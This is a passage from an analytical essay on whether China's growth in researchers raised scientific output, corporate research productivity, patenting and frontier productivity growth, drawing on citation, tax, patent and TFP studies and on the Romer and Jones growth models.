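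A rising average is impressive when output more than doubles in seven years, because quality would normally drop, but the rise is less certain than it looks. Papers from 2023 onwards have had little time to collect citations, and Wagner treats 2022 as the last dependable year. The world average is also shifting towards China's level, because China now writes almost a third of the papers included in it. And Chinese authors cite Chinese work heavily, so a growing number of Chinese papers raises the citation scores of earlier ones even if nobody abroad reads them. Chinese papers with foreign co-authors scored much higher, between 1.72 and 1.86 in each year from 2018 to 2022.

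An average can miss the few papers that matter most. The National Science Board therefore calculates what share of each country's articles are among the 1% most cited in their field and year. In 2022 this share was 1.7% for the United States, 1.3% for China and the European Union, and 1.1% for India and Japan. (These shares can all exceed 1% because an article with authors in several countries counts in full for each, and such articles tend to attract more citations.) China's share has risen every year since 2006. It roughly equals the American share in engineering and chemistry, but the United States is ahead in materials science, computer science, physics, biology and the health sciences.

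These figures are rates, while the rankings that China leads are mostly totals. At a rate of 1.3%, China's 899,000 articles in 2022 would include about 11,700 in the top 1%. In 2024, nearly 240,000 articles had both American and foreign authors. These were 41% of all articles with at least one American author, which implies a total of around 585,000. If the total was similar in 2022, a rate of 1.7% would put about 10,000 in the top 1%. The Chinese total is if anything too low, because it gives only partial credit for articles written with foreigners. On this rough calculation, China has more top papers than the United States, even though a smaller share of its papers reach the top. The United States has more per researcher, with about 6 top papers a year for every thousand researchers, compared with 4.4 in China.

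The Nature Index is another total, covering a small set of natural-science and health-science journals that a panel of working scientists chose as the places where they would most like to publish. According to *The Rise of China and the Global Production of Scientific Knowledge* (Ku and Mu, 2025), the index's "count" gives a country or university one point for every article with at least one author from there, while its "share" divides each article among all its authors. Six of the top 40 universities were Chinese in 2016, and nearly half were in 2024. China also publishes more in these journals than the United States does. Both measures increase with size and depend on whether a country specialises in the fields that the index covers.

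Totals matter more than rates for judging whether output rose in proportion to the workforce. China's output of top research seems to have grown faster than its workforce, at least partly because it started from so little.

### Who cites Chinese research

All these citation measures give a citation from a colleague the same weight as one from a rival abroad. Authors everywhere cite work from their own country more than its use elsewhere would suggest, which economists call home bias. *Paper tiger?*, by Qiu and colleagues, measured this bias using 202 million citations to the 3.75 million articles in its set of top journals.

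Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, and American articles received 37.1% of theirs from the United States. A large country will cite itself often simply because it writes so many papers. Qiu and colleagues therefore worked out what would happen if nationality made no difference. China would then supply the same fraction of the citations to every country's work, equal to its share of the world's papers. Home bias is whatever exceeds that fraction:

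- China: 57.2% − 14.9% = 42.3 percentage points
- United States: 37.1% − 21.2% = 15.9 percentage points

India and Iran had the largest home bias after China, at 23.2 points each. China ranked first in 18 of 20 fields. China's bias was already 28.5 points for papers from 2000, so the expansion did not create it, though it has grown since. In trade, by contrast, China's preference for its own goods and services is among the lowest of the countries compared.

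Qiu and colleagues then scaled down each country's home citations to the level expected without bias, which for China means counting each one as about a quarter of a citation. The average for a Chinese article falls from 39.7 citations to 23.0, and China drops from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

The ranking adds up citations from 2000 to 2021, and China published little for much of that time, so it should not be read as a description of today. The 42-point figure is probably too high, because it uses China's average share of papers over the whole period, whereas most citations to recent Chinese articles date from years when that share was larger. When Qiu and colleagues separated fields and periods, China's home bias exceeded the average country's by 27 to 32 points, still far more than any other country's.

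Home citations can reflect real use, as when a Chinese engineer builds on a Chinese result. But Qiu and colleagues point out that researchers may also cite work to please referees or powerful colleagues, and they find that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less often on the same topic as the work cited. That justifies some discount, but discarding three quarters of China's home citations seems severe.

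A gap in foreign citations might also mean that the papers are worse. In *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, a separate study of chemistry, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) tried to hold quality constant. They started with 751 of the most productive chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China. They matched 6,905 articles by the Chinese group with 9,287 by chemists in other countries. Matched articles came from the same journal and year, had similar numbers of authors, had senior authors at a similar career stage, and had received similar numbers of citations from outside the United States (after an adjustment for home bias).

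They then used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of medical and life-science literature, to find later American articles on closely related topics, which had a good reason to cite this work. This produced 188,753 pairs, each with an earlier article and a later American one. American authors cited the earlier article in 3.2% of pairs. If the earlier article came from China, the probability was about 0.9 percentage points lower, which is 28% of the overall rate.

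The citation discount was about half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States, although that estimate is statistically weak. Distance and language did not explain the discount. Scientists with Chinese names who worked in other countries did not face a similar discount, which counts against ethnic prejudice as the cause. None of the other leading chemistry countries had a significant discount, and articles from Switzerland and Germany were cited slightly more than expected. The gap showed no sign of closing for articles published between 2000 and 2018.

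This is the best evidence available on whether foreigners use Chinese research, but it covers a small part of science. Only 14% of the American articles that cited the matched work were on closely related topics by the algorithm's standard, so the estimate leaves out most citations. It also concerns elite chemists. If American scientists use the work of China's best chemists about three quarters as much as equally good work from elsewhere, the loss is moderate. But the typical researcher China added after 2000 is not an elite chemist, and the loss for that person's work could be much larger.

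Inventors also use scientific papers. American patents issued in 2024 cited scientific articles about 642,000 times, and 56% of those citations were to articles by foreign authors. Qiu and colleagues found a similar shortfall in patent citations to Chinese chemistry papers.

Ku and Mu looked for an effect that does not depend on whom scientists choose to cite, by asking whether university departments outside mainland China did better or worse when Chinese research surged in their specialties. They measured how much of each department's work in 1990–1995 was on topics where Chinese research later grew fast, then followed the department's output of highly cited papers (the top 10% in each field) from 1995 to 2020.

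| Field | Growth in highly cited papers at departments one standard deviation more exposed to China |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | 27% higher |
| Engineering and materials science | 36% higher |
| Clinical and life sciences | 8% lower |
| Other fields | Mostly higher, but too imprecise to tell |

In chemistry, this comes to about 9.5 extra papers for a department that started with 34. The results held when Ku and Mu left out papers with Chinese co-authors or Chinese funding. In most fields, the more exposed departments also cited Chinese research more. Ku and Mu conclude that new ideas from China helped chemists and engineers elsewhere more than the added competition hurt them, while in the life sciences the competition was stronger.

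China may have moved into topics that were about to take off anyway. Ku and Mu test for this by checking trends between 1980 and 1995, before China's rise. That check can catch topics that were already booming, but not ones that took off after 1995 for reasons unrelated to China. The positive result in chemistry is compatible with the citation discount there, because American chemists can neglect Chinese work relative to German work and still benefit from it.

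### Who leads the joint projects

The leadership of international teams provides another clue about the role of China's added researchers, since leaders decide what to study. *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (Wu, Esposito and Evans, 2024) uses a machine-learning model, based on published statements of who did what, to identify the leaders of nearly 6 million international teams. The share of leaders in collaborations between China and the United States who worked in China rose from about 30% in 2010 to 45% in 2023. If the trend continues in a straight line, the two countries will have equal numbers of leaders in 2027 or 2028. In collaborations between China and Britain, the numbers became equal in 2019.

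But China also supplies many of the people in supporting roles. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues subtract China's share of the supporters from its share of the leaders. A country with 45% of the leaders and 60% of the supporters, for example, would score minus 15 points. On this measure China does not reach parity with the United States until after 2087, and it never reaches parity in the highest-impact journals.

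The 2087 date is unreliable because it extrapolates six decades from little more than a decade of data. The difference between the two results is more useful. China has produced many scientists who lead international work and even more who assist in it, which is roughly what Cowen would expect. But the number of leaders grew along with the total, which is harder to reconcile with the view that adding people achieves little. The data also exclude the 82% of Chinese papers in 2025 that had no foreign co-author, all of which had Chinese leaders.

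### Fake papers

Some of the growth in papers comes from paper mills, businesses that produce fake articles and sell places on the author list. The National Science Board cites research that found the mills' published output doubles every 1.5 years. The total number of scientific articles takes more than a decade to double.

Retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws an article, have also risen sharply. The journal *Nature* counted more than 10,000 in 2023, then a record, and most came from a single publisher, Hindawi. That is about 0.3% of a year's articles, but retractions are a poor measure of fraud because journals often take years to withdraw a paper, many fakes go undetected, and some retractions correct honest mistakes. A rise can also mean that publishers are checking papers more carefully.

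Fraud would have to be very common to overturn the main comparison. If 5% of China's articles in 2022 were fake and none were in 2010, honest articles per Chinese researcher would still have risen by 29% over those years, instead of 35%. Fakes at that level would do more damage to scientists who have to sort them from real work than to this comparison. They would also do more damage to citation-based measures if the fakes cite one another.

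### From papers to ideas

Even a perfect count of honest papers would not measure discoveries. *Plea to publish less* (2022), an opinion piece, cites data in which the number of papers grew exponentially while the number of ideas grew linearly. If that is right, ideas per researcher have fallen steadily even though papers per researcher have not.

But counting ideas also requires a proxy. Ku and Mu, for example, count two-word phrases that had not appeared in the titles of a field's papers in the previous ten years. By that measure too, departments more exposed to China produced more new concepts in chemistry and engineering and fewer in the life sciences. The measure counts every new phrase equally, though, whether it names a breakthrough or a fashion. Citations have a related weakness. Top-cited papers are defined as the top 1%, so their share of the world's papers would stay the same even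 if every field slowed down at once.

Papers are therefore good evidence that China's new researchers took part in international science, and that some of them became leaders in it. They can't show whether ideas are getting harder to find, and they largely miss the company researchers who make up most of China's expansion. Successful company research may produce a cheaper process or a better product, and perhaps a patent, without anyone writing a paper.

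## Company research in China: spending, patents and productivity

Chinese companies pay for research because they expect higher sales, lower costs or a more valuable business, so company accounts are a better measure of its results than journal papers. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, used such accounts to measure research productivity in China and Germany, with the method Bloom and colleagues had used on American firms. It fell by about 24% a year in the Chinese companies, halving roughly every three years, and by about 5% a year in the German ones, close to the American rate.

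Most of the fall in the Chinese figure reflects how fast the companies expanded their research, so the figure is weaker evidence than it first appears for Cowen's view that adding people achieves little.

### How the study measures research productivity

Boeing and Hünermund started with the 3,947 companies listed on the mainland Chinese stock market between 2001 and 2019. The median company had 1,775 employees, and about two thirds were manufacturers. They divided each company's research spending by wages in China's science sector to get its number of "effective researchers". If a company spends 100 million yuan on research and scientists earn 100,000 yuan, it has 1,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money goes on equipment.

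They measured output as growth in sales, employment, sales per employee or stock market value. For each company, they averaged growth over 2001–2010 and over 2011–2019, divided each average by the average number of effective researchers, and compared the two results. They left out the crisis years 2008 and 2009, companies with fewer than three years of data in either decade, and any decade in which a company's output shrank. Companies with more researchers had more weight in the final average.

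| Measure of output | Chinese companies in the estimate | Effective researchers, growth per year | Research productivity in China, change per year | Research productivity in Germany, change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 516 | 21.4% | −27.3% | −7.8% |
| Employment | 332 | 24.0% | −15.4% | −7.0% |
| Sales per employee | 480 | 21.0% | −23.1% | −2.4% |
| Stock market value | 601 | 21.2% | −29.3% | – |
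| Sales of new products | – | – | – | −3.7% |

### Why the ratio had to fall

Suppose a company's sales grow by 10% a year in both decades, while its effective researchers increase from 100 in the first to 800 in the second. Research productivity, measured as sales growth per researcher, falls from 0.1 percentage points to 0.0125. This is a fall of seven eighths, or about 21% a year, and the number of researchers grows at the same rate. (The two rates are equal because they are compounded continuously.) To keep research productivity constant, sales would have had to grow by 80% a year in the second decade.

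The actual averages are close to those in this example. The effective number of researchers grew by 21.9% a year, while research productivity fell by 23.8% a year. If these rates also compound continuously, the companies' growth rate fell by the difference, 1.9% a year, so a company growing by 10% a year in the first decade would have grown by about 8.3% a year in the second. In that case, the expansion of research accounts for about 90% of the fall in research productivity. If the rates are ordinary annual percentages, the companies' growth rate roughly halved between the decades, and the expansion accounts for about three quarters of the fall in research productivity.

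The German companies' growth slowed at nearly the same pace as the Chinese companies', by about 2% a year on the first reading. The gap between the two countries' results therefore comes almost entirely from the number of effective researchers, which grew by about 3% a year in Germany and 22% in China.

The Chinese data are strong evidence against Romer's 1990 model, which the American data had already ruled out, but much weaker evidence on whether the added researchers were worth hiring.

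### Problems with the Chinese estimate

The estimates use only 8 to 15% of the listed companies. They exclude any company that first appears in the data after 2010, including many younger technology firms, and they exclude Huawei because it has never listed its shares. They also leave out decades in which a company's output shrank, which removes companies that spent heavily on research and failed. If such failures became more common in the 2010s, the true fall was steeper than the estimate.

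Other problems make the fall look too steep. On the corrected count, the number of researchers in China grew by 8 to 9% a year between 2003 and 2022, while effective researchers in the sample grew more than twice as fast. Some of these companies may have expanded faster than the country, but better reporting probably also contributed. The share of listed companies with research spending rose from 40.3% in the first decade to 90.6% in the second, and some of the newcomers had presumably done research before they reported it. If effective researchers had grown only as fast as the national count, and company growth had slowed just as much, research productivity would have fallen by about 10% a year.

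The method also credits all of a company's growth to its researchers. In the 2000s Chinese companies grew quickly by building factories, selling to new export markets and adopting foreign technology, often with very few researchers. The method therefore makes early research look much more productive than it was. If research in the example above caused only 1 of the 10 points of growth in the first decade and 3 of the 10 in the second, research productivity still fell, but by 10% a year instead of 21%.

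The OECD essay *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, based on the same study, describes two further limits. A company can grow by taking customers from a competitor, and then its research adds less to the economy than to its own sales. It can also grow by using other companies' discoveries, so a slowdown in these spillovers would look like a fall in the productivity of its own research.

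Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating the 24% figure. They found that research productivity fell by 7.3% a year between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, which is much closer to the German and American rates. China's total number of researchers grew by 6.6% a year between 2009 and 2022. If the number of effective researchers at the companies grew at a similar rate, the companies' output growth hardly slowed.

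The policy brief *More R&D, less growth?* (2020) attributes the Chinese decline to diminishing returns from catching up and to government programmes aimed at self-sufficiency and national security. The slower fall after 2010 fits the first explanation well, because the easy gains from foreign technology can run out only once. The data do not test the second explanation.

### Ordinary costs relabelled as research

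Some of the reported research never took place. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a tax break called InnoCom, which lets certified high-tech companies pay 15% tax on their profits. The normal rate for Chinese-owned companies was 33% before 2008 and has been 25% since. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research. Since 2008 that share has been 6% for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for those with sales above 200 million yuan. A company with sales of 300 million yuan therefore misses the whole tax break if it reports 8.9 million of research spending instead of 9 million.

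Tax records for 2008–2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year, show companies clustering just above each threshold. Small companies clustered at 6% but not at 3% or 4%, and large ones only at 3%. Large foreign-owned companies did not cluster at the old 5% threshold before 2008, when they already had low tax rates, but began to cluster at 3% after the government ended that special treatment. The tax break is the only plausible cause of this.

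Chinese accounting rules classify research as an administrative expense, along with business travel, office equipment and managers' salaries, so a company can relabel a real cost as research without forging an invoice. Chen and colleagues found that other administrative costs drop abruptly at each threshold. For large companies the drop is 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they need to qualify.

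They then fitted a model in which companies choose how much real research to do and how much other spending to relabel as research. On average, 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled, ranging from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of companies to 42.3% at the ninetieth. The average seems to cover only companies that moved up to a threshold, since even the tenth percentile is above zero. If so, the share for all company research is lower. The tax break also increased real research spending, by 16.4% at the median responding company.

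In the same model, doubling a company's real research raises its total factor productivity by 9%. Earlier studies, mostly of rich countries, found 2 to 17%. Chen and colleagues conclude that Chinese research only seemed to have low returns because so much of the reported spending was not for research. The 9% excludes anything competitors learn from the research, so it should be smaller than the 26% that Jones's preferred γ implies for a whole economy.

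Research productivity, or growth per researcher, can fall steeply while each doubling of researchers keeps raising a company's productivity at this rate. A company whose effective researchers grow ninefold in a decade doubles them slightly more than three times. Its productivity ends up 20 to 30% higher than it would have been, which adds 2 to 3 percentage points to annual growth. Each doubling has the same effect, but growth per researcher falls by 22% a year because each doubling takes twice as many new researchers as the one before. A fall in research productivity is therefore not evidence that a doubling now achieves less than it used to.

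Companies also misused direct grants. Boeing and Peters estimate in *Misappropriation of R&D Subsidies* that 42% of Chinese companies that received research subsidies between 2001 and 2011 spent some of the money on other things. This is a share of companies, not of money, so it can't be added to the 24.2%.

### Research in the wrong companies

Real research may also achieve little if the wrong companies do it. In *From Imitation to Innovation*, König, Song and colleagues (2020) examined about 110,000 Chinese manufacturers between 2007 and 2012. In their model, a company improves either by copying more productive companies it happens to encounter or by searching for something new. Copying works best for companies that are far behind. Companies near the front have few others to copy, so they gain more from searching. An efficient economy would therefore concentrate its research in its most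 productive companies.

In China, whether a company did research depended more on its size than on its productivity. Among the most productive 1% of companies, 20% did research, compared with 11.6% of the least productive tenth. Almost half of the largest 1% did. State-owned companies were 20 percentage points more likely to do research than otherwise similar private ones. König and colleagues attribute the weak link between productivity and research to distortions such as cheap credit for favoured companies, which let some companies grow larger than their productivity warrants and keep others too small.

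Companies that did research in 2007 increased their productivity 3.6 percentage points a year faster over the next five years than similar companies that did none. The advantage was 2.5 points for the third of research companies that spent least relative to their sales, 4.2 for the middle third and 4.4 for the top third. The small difference between the middle and top thirds suggests diminishing returns. Companies with good prospects may also choose to do more research, so research may not explain all of the advantage.

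In the basic version of the model, innovation directly produced 20% of productivity growth in a single period, and imitation produced 80%. But if innovation stopped for good, companies would eventually have nothing better left to copy, and growth would end.

König and colleagues also simulated an economy with half the variance in distortions. Long-run productivity growth rose from 3.6% to 4.7% a year, and the share of companies doing research rose from 12% to 16%. They call a permanent rise in growth arguably too optimistic, because much of China's growth comes from foreign technology and will fade as the country catches up. In a version that allows for this, the reform raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, and Chinese productivity eventually reaches 81% of the frontier's instead of 46%. Both results are simulated, but the potential gain from moving research to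 better companies is large compared with any observed gain from more spending.

The same model fitted to Taiwanese factories for 1999–2004 gives a typical attempt at innovation a 9% chance of success, compared with 5% in China. Relabelling could explain the difference. When König and colleagues changed the model to allow for companies faking research, they estimated that two thirds of the Chinese companies that reported research were faking it, and the estimated success rate of the honest ones rose above Taiwan's. But a version with no fakers fits the data about equally well, so these data can't show whether China had many honest companies with mediocre results or a few excellent ones among many fakes.

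The two cases call for different policies, but neither justifies paying every company to do more research. In the basic model, a moderate subsidy raises growth. A subsidy large enough to make every company innovate produces less growth than the moderate one, because no company is left to spread existing technology by copying. In a later column, *Innovation versus imitation* (2022), König and colleagues conclude that stimulating further research spending is neither necessary nor sufficient to sustain China's growth.

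### Patents

Judged by patents, China seems to be ahead of the United States. Applicants based in China filed about 1.8 million patent applications in 2024, while American applicants filed 501,831, according to *Patents highlights* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. (The US patent office received 603,194 applications that year, including those from foreign applicants.) In 2025 the Chinese total rose to 1.9 million and the American total fell to 489,766, according to WIPO figures reported by Xinhua.

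A company that wants protection in five countries may file five applications for one invention. WIPO therefore also groups applications into patent families, each covering a single invention. China's patent families rose from 165,800 in 2008 to around 1.5 million in 2022, while the world total rose from 0.95 million to 2.17 million. The number outside China fell from about 780,000 to 670,000. Japan's decline accounts for all of that drop. The total for other countries stayed roughly flat, even though they employed far more researchers in 2022 than in 2008.

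Chinese patent families per researcher more than tripled, from about 0.17 in 2008 to 0.57 in 2022, when the American figure was about 0.09. The average Chinese researcher is very unlikely to have had six times as many ideas as the average American, so patent families are a poor measure of ideas.

Research spending alone can't explain the rise in patenting. Chinese patenting grew by 23.5% a year between 2000 and 2019, according to Tang's comments on *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, about as fast as the number of effective researchers in the listed companies. But König and colleagues cite research on Chinese companies in which a 10% increase in research spending went with only 3% more patents, compared with 6 to 10% in the United States and Europe. At that rate, a 22% annual increase in research would have raised patenting by about 7% a year, so something else must have caused most of the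 growth. Local governments subsidised patent applications and set targets for how many were filed, which gave companies a reason to patent minor inventions or to split one invention among several patents. Subsidies and targets were not the only cause, because companies also had more reason to seek patent protection as the Chinese market grew.

Filings abroad are a better guide, because companies usually pay foreign fees and lawyers only for inventions they value. Only 3.3% of the Chinese patent families created in 2020–2022 included an application at more than one patent office. American applicants filed 231,536 applications abroad in 2024, Japanese applicants 181,963 and Chinese applicants 123,714. China had 12.4% of the families aimed at foreign markets in 2020–2021, and the United States had 20.6%. China produced about 19 such families a year for every thousand researchers, and the United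 States about 50. The comparison is somewhat unfair to China, whose companies have a large home market and less need to file elsewhere.

Chinese patent filings in other countries show a much more favourable trend, growing 3.6-fold between 2014 and 2024 while the number of Chinese researchers roughly doubled. Foreign filings per researcher rose by about 80 or 90%. Some of that increase must reflect growing exports, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a collapse in company researchers' output.

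China leads in applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets a company begin seeking patents in many countries with one filing. China's patent office received 78,648 of the world's 275,900 such applications in 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). That is 29%, well below China's 49% share of all patent applications. Huawei alone had 7,523, according to a list of the top applicants from WIPO (2026), equal to almost a tenth of the Chinese office's total. A treaty filing is cheaper than a set of national ones, and a company can abandon it before paying for protection anywhere.

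Evidence on how the quality of Chinese patents has changed is mixed. In *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rate the importance of Chinese patents from their abstracts, and found that average importance fell between 2000 and 2010 and then rose. Describing the research a year later, Boeing and colleagues (2025) conclude that Chinese patents have become narrower and less innovative over time and draw much less on foreign knowledge. The two accounts disagree about the most recent years, so neither firmly establishes whether quality is now rising or falling.

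Chinese patents still help to identify companies that innovate, even though the national total greatly exaggerates how much they innovate. When König and colleagues matched patents to manufacturers, nearly all the patents belonged to companies that reported research. Among those companies, the ones with patents also increased their productivity faster than the ones without, and the gap was widest among the most productive.

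### How much of the shortfall is real

Relabelling can explain only a limited part of the 23.8% annual fall in research productivity. A constant share of fake research would inflate both decades equally and leave the trend unchanged, so only an increase in that share could explain any of the fall. The figures in the table are based on the assumption most favourable to this explanation, that no company relabelled anything in the first decade.

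| Share of reported research that was fake in the second decade | Annual fall after correction | Part of the fall explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 0% |
| 24.2%, the average in Chen and colleagues | 21.0% | 12% |
| 42.3%, their ninetieth percentile | 18.3% | 23% |
| Two thirds, if fakers in König and colleagues spend as much as honest companies | 12.8% | 46% |

Mislabelled research explains at most about an eighth of the fall, taking the second row as the most reasonable upper limit. Its true contribution is probably smaller, because companies were already clustering at the old 5% threshold before 2008. Misallocation probably explains even less, because the distortions that König and colleagues measured were about as large in 2012 as in 2007. Distortions of a constant size lower what research achieves in any year, but they don't make it decline over time.

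Most of the remaining fall comes from companies that started with almost no research and expanded it very quickly, and from growth in the 2000s that had little to do with researchers. It is uncertain how much of the rest is a true decline in returns, because Chen and colleagues estimated the return for only one short period. The 7.3% annual fall in the 2010s is the best available guide because both problems affect it less. It is only about 2 percentage points steeper than the German and American declines.

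In Jones's model without duplication, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of technology. König and colleagues put productivity growth in Chinese manufacturing at 3% a year for 2007–2012. At that rate, the 23.8% fall would imply a β of about 8, higher than for American corn yields. The 7.3% fall would imply 2.4, a little below the 3 for the American economy. The two studies cover different companies and years, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think ideas became harder to find in Chinese companies than in American ones.

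## Whether science and productivity at the frontier sped up

Total factor productivity in American business grew by 0.9% a year in the 1990s and by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The world had more than two and a half times as many researchers in the later period. If productivity growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, as Romer's 1990 model predicts, it would have reached about 2.4% a year. Jones's theory, in which productivity growth follows the growth rate of the research workforce, fits much better, because that workforce grew at a fairly steady 3 to 3.5% a year.

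This supports Jones less than it seems to. On his preferred numbers, the researchers China has added since 1991 should so far have raised growth at the frontier by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year, and productivity growth varies by several times that amount for other reasons.

### Why American productivity is the better guide

A country that already uses the best available methods can't grow for long by copying, so its productivity best shows the effect of new ideas. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, conclude that the United States had the highest overall total factor productivity (TFP) of the large rich economies from 1985 to 2019, though not in every industry. The ranking depends partly on how economists compare prices between countries. In one series, French TFP was 23% above the American level in 2002 but below it by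 2019. A series anchored to the 2002 comparison would show France ahead throughout, which Fernald and colleagues consider misleading.

Ideas cross borders, so in the long run countries close to the frontier should grow at about the same rate as the frontier, wherever the researchers work. Fernald and colleagues cite International Monetary Fund research in which changes in American industries' total factor productivity took three or four years to reach Europe.

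China's own growth is a poor guide to whether the frontier sped up, because so much of it is catch-up. South Korea shows how large catch-up can be. Its output per hour of work rose from $13.9 in 1995 to $52.0 in 2024, after adjusting for prices, according to the OECD. South Korea hired many researchers in those years, but it produces only 62% as much per hour as the United States, so most of its growth could have come from methods that others already used. The same applies to China. In the model by König and colleagues, imitation accounted for 80% of Chinese manufacturers' productivity growth in any one period.

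World productivity has the same problem. In *World Productivity 1996-2014*, Fernald, Esfahani and Hobijn found that the growing weight of emerging economies offset a slowdown in advanced ones until 2008, after which world TFP growth declined. Most of the year-to-year variation came from shifts in employment between more and less productive industries across countries, which have little to do with discovery.

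American TFP is also an incomplete measure of what Chinese research has done for the world, because it reflects a Chinese idea only when producers in the United States use it. If a Chinese factory finds a cheaper way to make solar panels, American buyers gain from lower import prices, but American producers do not become more efficient.

### Productivity growth since 1950

*The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity* (Bergeaud, 2024) provides the longest comparable productivity series, using national records to reconstruct figures for the euro area back to 1890.

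| | TFP growth per year, United States | TFP growth per year, euro area |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 1975–1995 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1995–2005 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 2005–2022 | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Europe's 3.5% growth after the war was largely catch-up with the United States. The last row has the lowest figures in either series since 1890, and it covers the years when the number of researchers in the world nearly doubled. Jones notes that American investment in intellectual property, a broader measure that includes software and entertainment as well as research, also rose, from about 1% of national income in the 1930s to more than 6% in recent years.

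Growth in American total factor productivity (TFP) has recovered somewhat since 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 0.6% a year for 2007–2019 and 1.0% for 2019–2025, including 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows growth of 1.1% over the year to mid-2026, but a fall of 0.4% after adjusting for how hard companies were working their staff and machines.

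Other rich countries have done worse. TFP reduced economic growth in 14 of the 21 countries for which the OECD has recent figures, mostly for 2024. The United States and Japan were exceptions, with TFP adding about 1.1 percentage points to growth in each.

Output per hour in American business has risen faster than TFP. It grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2022, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). But output per hour is a worse measure of new ideas than TFP because it also rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker, and they have recently spent heavily on data centres and other AI infrastructure.

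American manufacturing TFP grew by 1.6% a year from 1990 to 2003 but by 0.4% a year from 2003 to 2021, and it has hardly grown since 2005. This slowdown was steeper than in business as a whole. Jones cites it in reply to the common objection that the statistics miss the value of free digital services, because manufacturing is easier to measure. The slowdown also makes it harder to argue that Chinese company research has already helped American producers a great deal, since much of that research is in manufacturing and its benefits should appear first in American factories.

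A different measurement problem affects the size of the figures more than their trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats research as capital, so it subtracts the return that American companies earn on their own research before calculating TFP. In 2024 research accounted for 0.7 points of the 2.7% growth in capital. Capital has a weight of a little over a third in the calculation, so research added about a quarter of a point of output growth that was not counted as TFP. Ideas that American companies pick up from Chinese researchers without paying for them still count toward TFP, so the problem does little to weaken the test of China's expansion.

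### What each theory predicted

These figures rule out the claim that a country, or the world, can permanently double its growth rate by doubling its number of researchers. American TFP growth divided by the number of researchers worldwide fell by more than half between the 1990s and 2019–2025.

Some later models keep part of Romer's idea by assuming that ideas get no harder to find for any one product. But they also assume that the number of products grows with the economy, which spreads researchers more thinly. Growth then depends on the number of researchers per product, so expanding the workforce need not raise growth. National productivity figures can't be used to distinguish these models from Jones's. Jones argues that evidence on individual products can, because research productivity also fell for computer chips, crops and medicines.

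Jones's model predicts that a research workforce growing by 3% a year will keep technology growing by about 1% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' average for total factor productivity (TFP) growth in 1987–2025 is close to the prediction, at 0.9% a year. But within that period, TFP growth in the American private business sector fell from 1.1% a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6% in 2003–2022.

How well the model fits this slowdown seems to depend on how much weight Chinese researchers are given. The model predicts no slowdown if they are counted fully, and an eventual slowdown of about a third if they are not counted at all. Jones suggests that slower growth in the number of researchers could be one reason productivity growth slowed.

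The model reacts too slowly for the slowdown in research workforce growth to be the main reason American TFP growth fell. Suppose β is 3, researchers do not duplicate each other's work, and growth in the research workforce slows from 4.1% to 2.8% a year, as the OECD's did after 2003. Fifteen years later, technological growth has fallen only from 1.37% to 1.18%, about 14%. American TFP growth fell by 45% within a few years. The model does not produce such a large, fast drop at any weight for Chinese researchers, from zero to full.

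Fernald and colleagues link the slowdown in productivity growth to the end of a boost from computers and the internet, which lasted from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. Some economists blame the 2008 financial crisis instead, but statistical tests date the American slowdown to between late 2004 and early 2006. The European slowdown came later, at about the same time as the crisis, so it fits both explanations.

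Fernald and colleagues also describe models in which the computer boom itself led to the later slowdown. Information technology lets the most productive companies expand into new markets until they mainly compete with each other and expect less profit from the next innovation. This weaker incentive to innovate slows growth even if ideas have become no harder to find. If this is part of the explanation, the fall in research productivity since the 1990s overstates how much harder discovery has become.

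### The world without China's researchers

The best way to judge what China's expansion achieved is to compare the actual world with one that lacked it. No such world exists to observe, but Jones's model gives an estimate. The world had 11.4 million researchers in 2022, of whom 2.6 million worked in China:

- With China: 11.4 million researchers
- Without China: 8.8 million researchers
- Ratio: 11.4 ÷ 8.8 = 1.30
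- Long-run gain if γ is one third: the cube root of 1.30 = 1.09, or 9%

If the whole gain arrived within three decades, it would raise annual growth by slightly less than 0.3 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for other values of γ and for the case in which a Chinese researcher adds half as much to the frontier as one elsewhere.

| | Long-run gain in technology | Added growth per year if it all arrives within 30 years |
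|---|---|---|
| Full weight, γ = 1/4 | 7% | 0.22 points |
| Full weight, γ = 1/3 | 9% | 0.29 points |
| Full weight, γ = 1 | 30% | 0.88 points |
| Half weight, γ = 1/4 | 4% | 0.12 points |
| Half weight, γ = 1/3 | 5% | 0.16 points |
| Half weight, γ = 1 | 15% | 0.47 points |

A weight of one half is only an illustration. Jones thinks it is unclear how much past Chinese research was catch-up, and the evidence on papers and patents suggests very different discounts.

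Even with full weight and γ at one third, 0.29 points is too high an estimate of the effect to expect by now. China already had perhaps 350,000 researchers in 1991, so not all of its 2.6 million are part of the expansion. Most of the added researchers arrived late in the period, and the gain from each takes decades to build up.

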